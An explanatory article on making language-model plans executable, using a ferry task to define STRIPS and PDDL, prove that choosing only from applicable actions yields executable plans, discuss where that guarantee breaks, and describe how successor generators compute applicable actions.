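# Choosing from applicable actions or translating into PDDL: how language-model plans are made executable, and what each way costs

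## Planning tasks, applicable actions and PDDL

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Its simplest form, classical planning, assumes that the starting situation is fully known, that every action has one predictable outcome, and that only the planner's own actions change anything. Programs have searched for such plans since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Most planning notations now in use descend from the one they devised for its inputs.

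Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a plan from a description of the task in ordinary English, but the plan often contains a step that cannot be carried out when it is reached. One remedy is to make the model choose from a list of the actions possible at each moment. Another is to translate the model's words, or the whole task, into a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that conventional software can check the plan or compute it. Both remedies rely on the same few definitions, which a toy problem with a ferry can illustrate.

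### A ferry and two cars

The ferry problem is a standard test in planning research. A ferry runs between places and carries at most one car. In this example, cars c1 and c2 and the empty ferry are at place l1, and both cars have to get to l2. In the version Jörg Hoffmann included in a public collection of planning problems, the ferry can sail directly from any place to any other, but it cannot sail to the place where it already is.

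A STRIPS description reduces a situation to a set of facts. Four kinds of fact are enough here, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which uses the ferry to generate training data, has the same four:

- at(c, p): car c is at place p
- on(c): car c is on the ferry
- at-ferry(p): the ferry is at place p
- empty-ferry: the ferry carries no car

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. The initial state of the example, s₀, is {at(c1, l1), at(c2, l1), at-ferry(l1), empty-ferry}. The goal is also a set of facts, {at(c1, l2), at(c2, l2)}, and a state satisfies the goal if it contains both facts. The ferry can end up at either location, because the goal has no fact about the ferry.

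The last part of a planning task is its actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). An action schema states these preconditions and effects once, with variables in place of particular cars and places, and the ferry needs three such schemas.

| Action schema | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
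|---|---|---|---|
| board(c, p) | at(c, p), at-ferry(p), empty-ferry | on(c) | at(c, p), empty-ferry |
| sail(p, q), with p and q different | at-ferry(p) | at-ferry(q) | at-ferry(p) |
| debark(c, p) | on(c), at-ferry(p) | at(c, p), empty-ferry | on(c) |

Filling in the variables with actual objects gives ground actions, and this task has ten of them:

- board(c1, l1), board(c1, l2), board(c2, l1), board(c2, l2)
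- debark(c1, l1), debark(c1, l2), debark(c2, l1), debark(c2, l2)
- sail(l1, l2), sail(l2, l1)

The number of ground actions grows quickly with the number of objects. With n cars and m places there are 2nm + m(m − 1) of them, so 20 cars and 10 places give 490.

### Applicable actions and successor states

Only some of the ten are possible at any given moment. Write pre(a), add(a) and del(a) for the three lists of a ground action a. The action is applicable in a state s if s contains all its preconditions:

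pre(a) ⊆ s

Taking the action leads to the successor state s′. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) defines s′ in the usual way, by removing the delete effects and then adding the add effects.

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The order matters only when an action deletes and adds the same fact. For example, if the rules allowed the ferry to sail from l1 to l1, that action would both delete and add at-ferry(l1). With the deletion first, the ferry stays at l1, but with the addition first, it would have no location. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024), which encodes planning tasks of this kind inside PDDL itself, follows the same convention, so a fact that an action both adds and deletes is true afterwards.

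In s₀ three actions are applicable: board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1) and sail(l1, l2). Both cars are on land, which rules out all four debark actions. The other two board actions need a car and the ferry at l2, and sail(l2, l1) needs the ferry there.

Applying board(c1, l1) removes the facts at(c1, l1) and empty-ferry and adds on(c1), so the new state is {on(c1), at(c2, l1), at-ferry(l1)}. Two actions are applicable in this state, debark(c1, l1) and sail(l1, l2). Boarding c2 is no longer possible because the ferry is full.

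A plan is a sequence of ground actions. The shortest one that works here has seven steps.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | board(c1, l1) | on(c1), at(c2, l1), at-ferry(l1) |
| 2 | sail(l1, l2) | on(c1), at(c2, l1), at-ferry(l2) |
| 3 | debark(c1, l2) | at(c1, l2), at(c2, l1), at-ferry(l2), empty-ferry |
| 4 | sail(l2, l1) | at(c1, l2), at(c2, l1), at-ferry(l1), empty-ferry |
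| 5 | board(c2, l1) | at(c1, l2), on(c2), at-ferry(l1) |
| 6 | sail(l1, l2) | at(c1, l2), on(c2), at-ferry(l2) |
| 7 | debark(c2, l2) | at(c1, l2), at(c2, l2), at-ferry(l2), empty-ferry |

No plan can be shorter. Each car has to board and debark, which makes four steps, and a ferry with room for one car must cross twice loaded and come back once in between, which makes three more. (Carrying c2 first gives another plan of the same length.)

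The plan is executable because each action is applicable in the state left by the actions before it. It is valid because it is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the goal. Neither property guarantees that the description is faithful, meaning that it matches the real ferry and what the user asked for.

A program can easily check a plan by starting from s₀ and working through the steps. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests whether every line parses as a ground action, whether each action's preconditions hold in the state reached so far, and whether the goal holds at the end. Finding a plan is much harder. Deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. The ferry task has only 16 reachable states, so even blind search solves it instantly.

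### The two PDDL files

PDDL is a standard language for writing such descriptions. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (*PDDL*, 1998) designed it for a planning competition held that year, so that different planners could run on the same problems. They meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice on how to solve the problem. A task has two parts, normally kept in separate files. The domain file holds what every ferry task has in common: the types of object, the predicates (the kinds of fact) and the action schemas.

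```
(define (domain ferry)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types car place)
  (:predicates
    (at ?c - car ?p - place)
    (on ?c - car)
    (at-ferry ?p - place)
    (empty-ferry)
    (different ?p ?q - place))

  (:action board
    :parameters (?c - car ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?c ?p) (at-ferry ?p) (empty-ferry))
    :effect (and (on ?c)
                 (not (at ?c ?p))
                 (not (empty-ferry))))

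  (:action sail
    :parameters (?p ?q - place)
    :precondition (and (at-ferry ?p) (different ?p ?q))
    :effect (and (at-ferry ?q)
                 (not (at-ferry ?p))))

  (:action debark
    :parameters (?c - car ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (on ?c) (at-ferry ?p))
    :effect (and (at ?c ?p)
                 (empty-ferry)
                 (not (on ?c)))))
```

The problem file holds one particular task: its objects, its initial state and its goal.

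```
(define (problem two-cars)
  (:domain ferry)
  (:objects c1 c2 - car
            l1 l2 - place)
  (:init (at c1 l1) (at c2 l1)
         (at-ferry l1) (empty-ferry)
         (different l1 l2) (different l2 l1))
  (:goal (and (at c1 l2) (at c2 l2))))
```

A question mark in front of a name marks a variable. An effect of the form (not ...) deletes a fact, so there is no separate delete list. The initial state lists only true facts, and a planner treats all others as false. If an author forgets to write (empty-ferry), no car can ever board, because the planner treats the ferry as not empty even though it carries nothing.

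The predicate "different" stops the ferry from sailing to the place where it already is. No action changes this predicate, so the same facts about it hold throughout. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, an online guide, calls such predicates static. Strictly, the schema for sail also has the ground actions sail(l1, l1) and sail(l2, l2), but the count of ten leaves them out because their preconditions can never hold.

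PDDL can express much more than STRIPS. In an example from the 1998 manual, moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it, so the action's effects depend on what the briefcase contains at the time. Ghallab and colleagues expected few planners to handle the whole language, which is why a domain file begins by listing the features it requires.

### Where a language model comes in

The most direct method is to give a language model the task and have it write the whole plan. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, call this using the model as a planner. A program may check the plan but does not generate any of it.

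A model can also choose one action at a time, with each action carried out in a simulator or the real world before the model picks the next. This does not by itself ensure that the model picks applicable actions. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) let models act step by step in a simulator. The models could look up the current state at any time, and one inapplicable action ended the attempt. Between 66 and 68 percent of the attempts at solvable tasks ended that way, and the models looked up the state before only 7.3 percent of their actions. To rule out inapplicable actions, a program has to compute the applicable ones and accept no others.

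In the third role, the model writes the domain file, the problem file or both, and a classical planner finds the plan. Kagitha and colleagues call this using the model as a formalizer. In an intermediate version, the model writes the plan in ordinary language, and each step is then translated into a formal action.

Some language models gain more than others from the formalizer role, in which they write PDDL instead of planning directly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares the two approaches on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, a standard test of planning in language models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a pipeline that wrote PDDL solved every task in three of the sets and over 90 percent in the fourth, far more than the same model solved by planning directly. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 percent when planning directly and 91.6 percent with the pipeline.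 Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent with both approaches.

### Why plans written freely fail

Bad plans for the ferry are easy to write. "Board c1, board c2, sail to l2, unload both" looks plausible but fails at the second step because the ferry is already full. A plan that unloads c1 at l2 and then boards c2 at l1 fails because the ferry is still at l2. A plan may also include an action that does not exist, such as towing the second car.

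In practice, most plan failures come from unmet preconditions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had models write whole plans for 40 solvable tasks in five domains, described in English. They checked each plan with VAL, a standard plan checker, against PDDL files that the models never saw. Depending on the prompting method, 46 to 64 percent of the plans contained an inapplicable action, and such plans made up 89 percent of the failures. Another 2.5 to 9 percent ran to the end but missed the goal, and 1.3 percent of outputs were malformed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. The researchers chose these older models because they were not trained for long reasoning.

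An earlier study, *What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024), tested skills that planning depends on by giving models a state and a list of actions and asking for the resulting state. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of seven models, was right 69 percent of the time, and the models' average success fell by 80 percent as the list grew from one action to seven. The researchers examined 30 mistakes. In ten, the model put an object in two conflicting conditions at once; in eight, it ignored an action; and in four, it included the effect of an action that had never happened. In one of these four, a car boarded a ferry and the ferry sailed, but GPT-4 Turbo described the car as standing at the new place and the ferry as empty, as if someone had unloaded the car.

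Hirsch and colleagues also asked models which of four actions was applicable. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When car c0 was on land in a ferry problem, Llama 3 answered that c0 could debark, which was impossible and not one of the four options.

Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the PDDL files of 360 new and difficult tasks and had them write whole plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best of three classical planners, given half an hour per task, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152.

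Smaller and cheaper models still write many plans that do not run. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) tests models on tasks that call for software tools. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, 23 percent of planning turns ended in an invalid plan even after one attempt at repair, compared with 19 percent for Qwen3-32B and 4 percent for GPT-5 mini. Even the strongest models may return an invalid plan or miss one that exists, as Corrêa and colleagues point out. They ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

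## Why a choice among applicable actions is executable

Corrêa and colleagues let models write plans freely and used a checker to reject the invalid ones. A program can instead prevent the model from adding any action whose preconditions are unmet. At each step, the program lists the applicable actions, accepts only a choice from that list, and computes the new state and the next list. This is list-restricted choice, and a short proof shows that every sequence built this way is executable.

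### From a well-formed answer to the right plan

People often call a plan "correct" without saying which of several properties they mean. The table distinguishes five of these properties using the ferry task with two cars. Each of the first four examples has the property in its row but lacks the one in the next row.

| Property | What it requires | Ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed output | The text parses as a ground action | board(c1, l2) at the start, when the car and the ferry are both at l1 |
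| Applicable action | The current state contains all its preconditions | board(c1, l1) and board(c2, l1), each applicable at the start but impossible one after the other |
| Executable plan | Each action is applicable in the state left by the ones before it | board(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2), debark(c1, l2), which leaves c2 behind |
| Valid plan | The plan is executable and ends in a state that satisfies the formal goal | The seven-step plan, when the user also asked for the ferry to come back |
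| Plan true to the request | The plan is valid, and the formal task matches the real one and the user's wishes | The seven-step plan followed by sail(l2, l1) |

A sequence of well-formed actions can still fail. *SmartPM* (2018) gives an example with two locked doors. Unlocking door d1 and then opening door d2 is a well-formed sequence, but it fails because d2 is still locked.

### The proof

Write A(s) for the set of all ground actions applicable in a state s:

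A(s) = {a : pre(a) ⊆ s}

A program called a successor generator computes this set, along with the state to which each action leads. Starting with i = 0, list-restricted choice repeats three steps:

1. The successor generator computes A(sᵢ).
2. The language model picks an action aᵢ₊₁ from A(sᵢ).
3. The successor generator computes sᵢ₊₁, the state to which aᵢ₊₁ leads.

The procedure stops when the state satisfies the goal, when the list is empty or when it reaches a step limit.

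After any number of steps n, the sequence a₁, …, aₙ is executable from s₀ and leads to sₙ. The proof, by induction, shows that this holds for zero steps and that if it holds for n steps, it also holds for n + 1.

For n = 0, the sequence is empty. It contains no action that could fail, and the state is still s₀.

Suppose the claim holds for n steps, so that the first n actions are executable and lead to sₙ. The model picks the next action from A(sₙ), so pre(aₙ₊₁) ⊆ sₙ. This action is therefore applicable in sₙ, and the sequence of n + 1 actions is executable. By the definition of a successor state, the sequence leads to sₙ₊₁, which completes the proof.

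If the procedure returns a plan only when sₙ satisfies the goal, every plan it returns is also valid. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, prove this for their planner, LMPlan. In LMPlan, the language model writes a Python program once per domain, and the program takes a state and its applicable actions and returns one of those actions. The program may contain mistakes, so the surrounding code replaces any output that is not on the list with a random applicable action. The proof covers this case too, because it makes no assumption about how each action is chosen.

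On the ferry, the seven-step plan arises from these lists:

| Step | Applicable actions | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | board(c1, l1), board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | board(c1, l1) |
| 2 | debark(c1, l1), sail(l1, l2) | sail(l1, l2) |
| 3 | debark(c1, l2), sail(l2, l1) | debark(c1, l2) |
| 4 | board(c1, l2), sail(l2, l1) | sail(l2, l1) |
| 5 | board(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | board(c2, l1) |
| 6 | debark(c2, l1), sail(l1, l2) | sail(l1, l2) |
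| 7 | debark(c2, l2), sail(l2, l1) | debark(c2, l2) |

The impossible plan "board c1, board c2" cannot arise, because board(c2, l1) disappears from the list as soon as c1 is on the ferry.

Restricting each choice to the list of applicable actions rules out nearly all action sequences. With ten ground actions, there are 10⁷ possible sequences of seven actions. Only 249 of them are executable from s₀, and list-restricted choice can produce exactly those. Only two of these reach the goal, one for each order of the cars.

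### What has to be true

The proof concerns a formal description of a ferry. It carries over to a real ferry on five premises:

- The formal rules match the world.
- The tracked state is the real state.
- Every action on the list is applicable.
- A program forces the output into the list.
- Nothing changes between listing an action and taking it.

Suppose c2 is a van too tall for the ferry's low deck. The domain file contains no fact about height, so board(c2, l1) still appears on the list of applicable actions. A height precondition would fix this case, but the ramp might also be jammed or the van's battery flat. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, calls this the qualification problem. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. However many such conditions a description includes, someone can think of another.

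McCarthy's answer was a form of reasoning that assumes nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts imply an obstacle. A PDDL file relies on a cruder version of that assumption, since a planner treats the listed preconditions as sufficient for an action to be performed. Knowing an action's effects is not enough to justify that assumption, so *Metatheory of actions* separates statements about those effects from statements about when an agent is guaranteed to be able to perform the action.

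An action's predicted effects can also be wrong. A strong current might carry the ferry past l2, so the ferry can execute sail(l1, l2) and still end up somewhere else. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how a robot's plan can be valid for the predicted transition but fail because the physical action differs from the commanded one.

Even with correct rules, an action listed as applicable can fail if the tracked state is wrong. If c2 is at l2 but the problem file puts it at l1, the first list includes board(c2, l1), which fails because c2 is not there. Such an error can stay hidden for a few steps. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) reports experiments with Coin Collector, a text game about finding a coin in a set of rooms. In a version without the connections between rooms, methods that planned on assumptions about the map reached a room other than the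 planned one in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds. The game accepted all of these moves, but in 805 of those rounds it rejected a later action from the same plan.

The induction also assumes that the list is correct. If a bug makes the successor generator ignore the precondition empty-ferry, the list still contains board(c2, l1) after c1 boards, and the model may pick it. The induction then fails at the step that infers pre(aₙ₊₁) ⊆ sₙ from the action's membership in the list.

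This kind of mistake is likely when a language model, rather than a program with explicit rules, judges what is possible. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) has an example from a simulated household. A model with access to records of similar past actions predicted that an agent would pick up a soap bottle from a garbage can. In the simulator, the command had no effect. The records came from the same task and involved the same kind of object and place, but the model missed the detail that made this particular command impossible. (Estimates of feasibility learned from data carry the same risk.)

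A model may still choose an action outside a correct list in its prompt, such as answering "board both cars" when given the three actions possible at the start. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, lists the allowed moves in the prompt and uses a program to check the answer. A move outside the list ends the game with a penalty. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) also lists actions in the prompt and checks the answer. If an answer fails the check, the system records the failure and, where possible, substitutes a legal action, so the game continues with a move the model did not choose.

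Any action substituted for an illegal choice must also be applicable. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) includes a stock-trading task in which any illegal choice counts as "hold", which is always possible. The ferry task has no action that is always possible, so a fixed default such as sail(l1, l2) would be inapplicable whenever the ferry is already at l2.

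The check must also cover every way the model can act. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that plays puzzle games by writing a program that simulates the game and using it to plan. A plan executor is supposed to handle the agent's moves, but the agent also has direct access to the game and can bypass the executor.

Finally, the state must not change between listing the applicable actions and executing the chosen one. The successor generator may list board(c1, l1) correctly, but if the owner of c1 drives away while the language model is generating its answer, the action fails. Classical planning assumes that such changes don't happen. *Planning for Contingencies* gives the example of a car trip, where this means assuming that nobody else will use the car and empty its tank. According to the paper, such assumptions are realistic in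 few domains, but relying on them may still be worthwhile if uncertainty is small or recovery is easy.

A program can at least detect when the world differs from the model. The executor for the puzzle games runs each action in both the simulation and the real game, compares the resulting screens, and stops at the first difference. It cannot prevent the first wrong prediction, but it keeps the agent from continuing with a plan based on a state the game is not in.

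### Unsound lists and incomplete lists

A list can be wrong by containing too much or too little, and the consequences are very different. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, give definitions that make the difference precise. They treat a model as a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. Write T(M) for the transitions of the formal model and T(W) for those of the real system. The model is sound if it contains no transition that the real system lacks, and complete if it contains all the transitions the real system has:

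sound: T(M) ⊆ T(W)

complete: T(M) ⊇ T(W)

If the model is sound and the initial state is correct, every sequence that is executable in the model is executable in reality, because each transition in the sequence also exists in reality. Executability therefore doesn't require the rules to match the world exactly. The rules may forbid some possible actions, as long as they never allow an impossible one and always predict the right result for the actions they allow.

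A list, likewise, is sound if every action on it is applicable and complete if every applicable action is on it. The ferry shows what each kind of error does:

| Error in the list | Is every choice executable? | Valid plans still available |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Both seven-step plans and longer ones |
| debark(c1, l1) is always missing | Yes | Both seven-step plans and some longer ones |
| sail(l2, l1) is always missing | Yes | None |
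| board(c2, l1) appears while c1 is on the ferry | No | All of them, mixed with sequences that fail |

Leaving out debark(c1, l1) does little harm, since no sensible plan unloads c1 where it started. Leaving out sail(l2, l1) makes the task unsolvable, because the ferry can take one car to l2 but can never go back for the other. The list still never becomes empty, since the model can keep boarding and unloading the first car at l2 forever. These actions all work, so the missing action can't be detected from the run.

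Soundness alone is easy to achieve and of little use. Aineto and Scala point out that a model whose preconditions can never hold is trivially sound. Likewise, a list of applicable actions that is always empty never causes a failed action.

Their method for learning a model from observations can produce an incomplete list. To be safe, it initially treats every fact that was true each time an action succeeded as a precondition of that action. If c1 has only boarded at l1 while c2 was at l2, the learned preconditions for board(c1, l1) include at(c2, l2). In the ferry task, c2 starts at l1, so the learned model does not allow c1 to board. Observing c1 board at l1 once while c2 is also there would remove the false precondition.

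The opposite policy allows everything that the observations have not ruled out. The resulting model is complete, so it contains a plan whenever the real system has one, but many of its other plans may fail. Aineto and Scala learn both models and show that, with enough demonstrations, both become the true model.

### A guarantee relative to a model

A classical planner's plans are executable for the same reason as a sequence chosen from lists of applicable actions. Greedy best-first search, a common method, repeatedly takes the most promising state found so far and generates a successor for each applicable action, until it finds a goal state. Each path in the search grows by one applicable action at a time, so the same induction applies.

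The planner's guarantee also holds only relative to its model. A sound planning algorithm ensures that a plan's steps fit together according to the model, but *DPOCL*, which presents a planner for composing texts, states that soundness does not guarantee that the plan will succeed. If a plan fails, its record of which step was meant to establish which condition can help locate the error in the model.

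Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, makes a similar argument about computer programs in general. In 1960, an American missile-warning system mistook the rising moon for an attack. Smith argues that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented this if the designers had left the moon out of the specification, because such a proof only compares the program with its specification.

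Showing that a model's guarantee also holds in the world requires showing that the model predicts the world correctly at each step. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which learns abstract descriptions of a robot's skills, argues this by induction. If every abstract action correctly predicts the abstract description of the real state that its skill produces, then the whole abstract plan correctly predicts the whole execution. The proof is short, and the harder part is establishing its premise for a real robot.

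List-restricted choice therefore rests on the same type of guarantee as task translation, in which a language model writes the PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. They differ chiefly in who writes the model of the task. For list-restricted choice, a person usually writes it as a domain file or programs it into the game, while in translation the language model writes it and may misread the task description.

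In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) measured how often plans that follow a model's own PDDL fail on the actual task. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 block-stacking tasks and had it write both PDDL files for each. A classical planner found plans for 64 of the tasks. The researchers checked these plans against trusted PDDL files that GPT-4o had never seen, and 60 were correct. The other four followed GPT-4o's rules but broke the real ones or missed the real goal.

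A person can write a bad domain file. A developer can also compute lists of applicable actions from PDDL that a language model wrote, and the choices are then executable only in the language model's version of the task.

### Plans that run but do not succeed

*Every Action Based Sensor* (2020) lists separate conditions that a plan must meet to solve a problem. The plan must never attempt an unavailable action, must lead to the goal, and must be finite. Choosing from a list of applicable actions guarantees only the first condition.

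The proof does not rule out plans that keep returning to the same states. A model could sail the ferry to l2, back to l1 and to l2 again without ever boarding a car, and every one of these actions would be applicable. The ferry task has only 16 reachable states, so any run of 16 actions must visit some state twice.

A program could forbid actions that lead to a state already visited. Every run would then end, though perhaps not at the goal. Suppose the model begins by sailing the empty ferry to l2. The only applicable action there is to sail back, which leads to the initial state and is forbidden. The run stops after one action, even though the task is easy to solve. To guarantee a plan, the program would need a search that can go back and try another branch.

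Gross and colleagues found that choosing only legal actions was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. In one of their tasks, small open models steered a taxi that had to reach a gas station before its fuel ran out. The researchers counted the faulty actions and used a model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, to calculate the probability that the taxi would run out of fuel. Llama 3.2, Gemma 3n and Mistral produced no faulty actions, but their taxis were certain to run out. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model produced two faulty actions, and its taxi never ran out.

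Success depends heavily on which applicable action is chosen. Choosing randomly among applicable actions solved 3 percent of the simple ferry tasks used by Hirsch and colleagues, while a search guided only by the number of goals already achieved solved 63 percent.

The programs in LMPlan could take only applicable actions, but their success varied widely by domain. Chen and colleagues tested them on 90 tasks in each of ten domains. The programs solved every task in six domains, including ferry, but none in Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a crate pushed into a corner can never be moved out. In total they solved 563 of the 900 tasks, slightly more than the 557 solved by LAMA, a strong classical planner. LAMA's search is guaranteed to find a plan eventually if one exists and the number of states is finite, but the tests allowed only half an hour per task. The programs have no such guarantee,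 and some of them chose unnecessary actions at random that undid earlier progress.

The proof also needs a formal goal to show that an executable plan is valid. If the user says only "get the cars across", a program has no set of facts to compare with the current state. Someone has to write the goal formally, or the model has to decide when it has finished. The model may stop too early, after delivering c1, and the list of applicable actions cannot show this mistake.

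*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), an early study of household tasks, shows that many executable plans can be incorrect when the goal is stated only in words. A plan counted as correct if at least 70 percent of human judges considered it correct. All the plans written by people were executable, but only 66 percent met this standard. Small models such as GPT-2 wrote many executable plans, but most were incorrect, often because they repeated the example in the prompt or left out necessary steps.

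Even a carefully written goal may omit part of the request. Suppose the user wants c1 to cross first because a doctor is waiting in it. A STRIPS goal describes only the final state, so {at(c1, l2), at(c2, l2)} doesn't specify the order of the crossings. A plan that carries c2 first is therefore executable and valid, even though it isn't what the user asked for.

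## Computing the list and making a model choose from it

List-restricted choice needs a successor generator to list the applicable actions and a second program to keep the language model's answer on that list.

### How a successor generator works

The simplest successor generator fills in every action schema with every combination of objects before planning starts. In each state, it checks the stored ground actions and keeps those whose preconditions all hold. In the initial state of the ferry problem with two cars, it checks ten actions and keeps three. With |A| ground actions and |F| possible facts, one pass takes at most about |A| × |F| steps, and usually far fewer, because most actions have only a few preconditions.

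This method becomes impractical when there are too many ground actions. With m objects, a schema with k variables can have up to mᵏ ground actions. For 100 objects, that is up to a million with three variables and a trillion with six. Types reduce the number, since board(c, p) combines only cars with places. But *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025) points out that the ground version of a task can still be exponentially larger and may not fit into memory.

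A lifted successor generator works directly from the schemas and builds ground actions only when a state calls for them. Corrêa, Pommerening and colleagues (2020), in *Lifted Successor Generation Using Query Optimization Techniques*, do this by treating the state as a database and the preconditions of each schema as a query. Each predicate becomes a table, and each true fact becomes a row in it. In the initial state of the ferry task, the table for "at" has the rows (c1, l1) and (c2, l1), and the table for "at-ferry" has the single row l1. The applicable instances of board(c, p) come from three operations:

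1. Take the rows of "at", which give (c1, l1) and (c2, l1) as candidates for c and p.
2. Join them with "at-ferry", which keeps only the rows whose place is also the ferry's. Both rows remain.
3. Check that "empty-ferry" is true. It is, so the result is board(c1, l1) and board(c2, l1).

The program never builds board(c1, l2), because no row pairs c1 with l2. For sail(p, q), joining "at-ferry" with the static predicate "different" leaves only sail(l1, l2). The table for "on" is empty, so debark has no applicable instance. Once c1 has boarded, "empty-ferry" is false, so the query for board returns nothing.

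Joins can take a lot of computation even when the final list is short. Suppose an action requires three people who all know one another, with the preconditions knows(a, b), knows(b, c) and knows(c, a). One person knows 999 others, who know only that person, so there are 1,998 facts counting both directions. Joining the first two preconditions produces 999,000 rows, and the third eliminates all of them. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) calls this the join-explosion problem. Evaluating such queries is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

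The trouble in this example comes from the circle a–b–c–a. A simple test shows whether a schema contains such a circle. The test removes a precondition if some other precondition contains all the variables that the first shares with the rest, and repeats this until it can remove no more. If only one precondition is left, the schema is acyclic. For board, at(c, p) contains the variable of at-ferry(p), and empty-ferry has no variables, so the test removes both. In the example with three people, each precondition shares two variables with the rest, and no other single precondition contains both, so the test removes none.

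For acyclic schemas, a program can first discard every row that has no match in the other tables. Joining the tables then produces no intermediate result larger than the final one, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the state and the number of applicable actions. Corrêa and colleagues found that most schemas in the standard planning benchmarks are acyclic. On tasks with too many ground actions to store, their planner solved almost three times as many as the best earlier lifted planner. On ordinary competition tasks, it did worse in most domains than a planner that builds all ground actions in advance.

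*Lifted Planning*, by Corrêa and De Giacomo, surveys other methods, including one planner that passes its queries to the database program SQLite. Another method, by Ståhlberg, builds a graph with a node for every assignment of an object to a variable, such as c = c1, and links two nodes if the state allows them together. A set of mutually linked nodes, one for each variable, is a candidate action. If no precondition has more than two arguments, these candidates are exactly the applicable actions. Otherwise, some candidates may not be applicable, so the program has to check each one against the state.

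### Two hundred actions, at most ten applicable

In Blocksworld, another standard test, a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The arm holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Blocksworld has four schemas: pickup(b) takes block b from the table, putdown(b) puts it on the table, stack(b, u) puts it on another block u, and unstack(b, u) lifts it off u.

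With n blocks, pickup and putdown have n ground actions each. Stack and unstack have n(n − 1) each, since a block cannot stand on itself. The total is

2n + 2n(n − 1) = 2n²

which is 200 for ten blocks.

If the arm is empty, each clear block allows exactly one action. The arm can pick it up if it is on the table or unstack it if it is on another block. At most ten blocks are clear, so at most ten actions are applicable. If the arm holds a block, it can put the block on the table or stack it on one of at most nine clear blocks, which again makes at most ten actions. With n blocks, no more than n of the 2n² ground actions are ever applicable, so with 100 blocks the list contains at most 100 of the 20,000 actions.

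### Why software should make the list

A developer could also ask the language model which actions are applicable. In the four-option test by Hirsch and colleagues, the prompt explained each action's preconditions and effects, gave solved examples and described the current state. Even with this help, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 71 percent success, ranging from 86 percent in a domain about a robot carrying balls to 38 percent in a grid with locked doors. Llama 3 averaged 57 percent, and the other five models averaged between 21 and 34 percent, close to what guessing would achieve. In one Blocksworld question, Llama 3 chose to pick up block b5 although the arm was already holding b4.

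*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test built from 13 planning domains. For each state, a program computes the applicable actions, then generates either a yes/no question about one action or a multiple-choice question with one applicable action and three inapplicable ones. In one domain, eight people each hold one item and can swap, and a typical wrong option has someone trade an item that another person holds. Six other kinds of question cover skills such as predicting effects and checking plans. Across all seven kinds, GPT-4o answered 78.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and OpenAI's o1-preview 87.3 percent.

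A planner, however, is not given a shortlist of four options. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked models to list all applicable actions, and counted an answer as correct only if it included every one and no others. In 11 of the 13 domains, the correct list always had fewer than ten actions. The best model, o1-preview, gave the exact list 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for GPT-4o, 5 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and those of the gpt-oss models to 4,000, which may have hurt models that write long reasoning before they answer.

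Some of these lists omitted actions but invented none, and when Kokel and colleagues gave such lists partial credit, o1-preview's score rose to 57 percent. Supplying the PDDL files along with the English description raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21 to 32 percent, but a program can compute the exact list from those files.

Open models from 2026 show the same gap between recognizing an applicable action and listing all applicable actions. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. On average, the models chose the applicable action from four options about 79 percent of the time and answered yes/no questions correctly about 82 percent of the time, but wrote the complete list correctly only 15.5 percent of the time.

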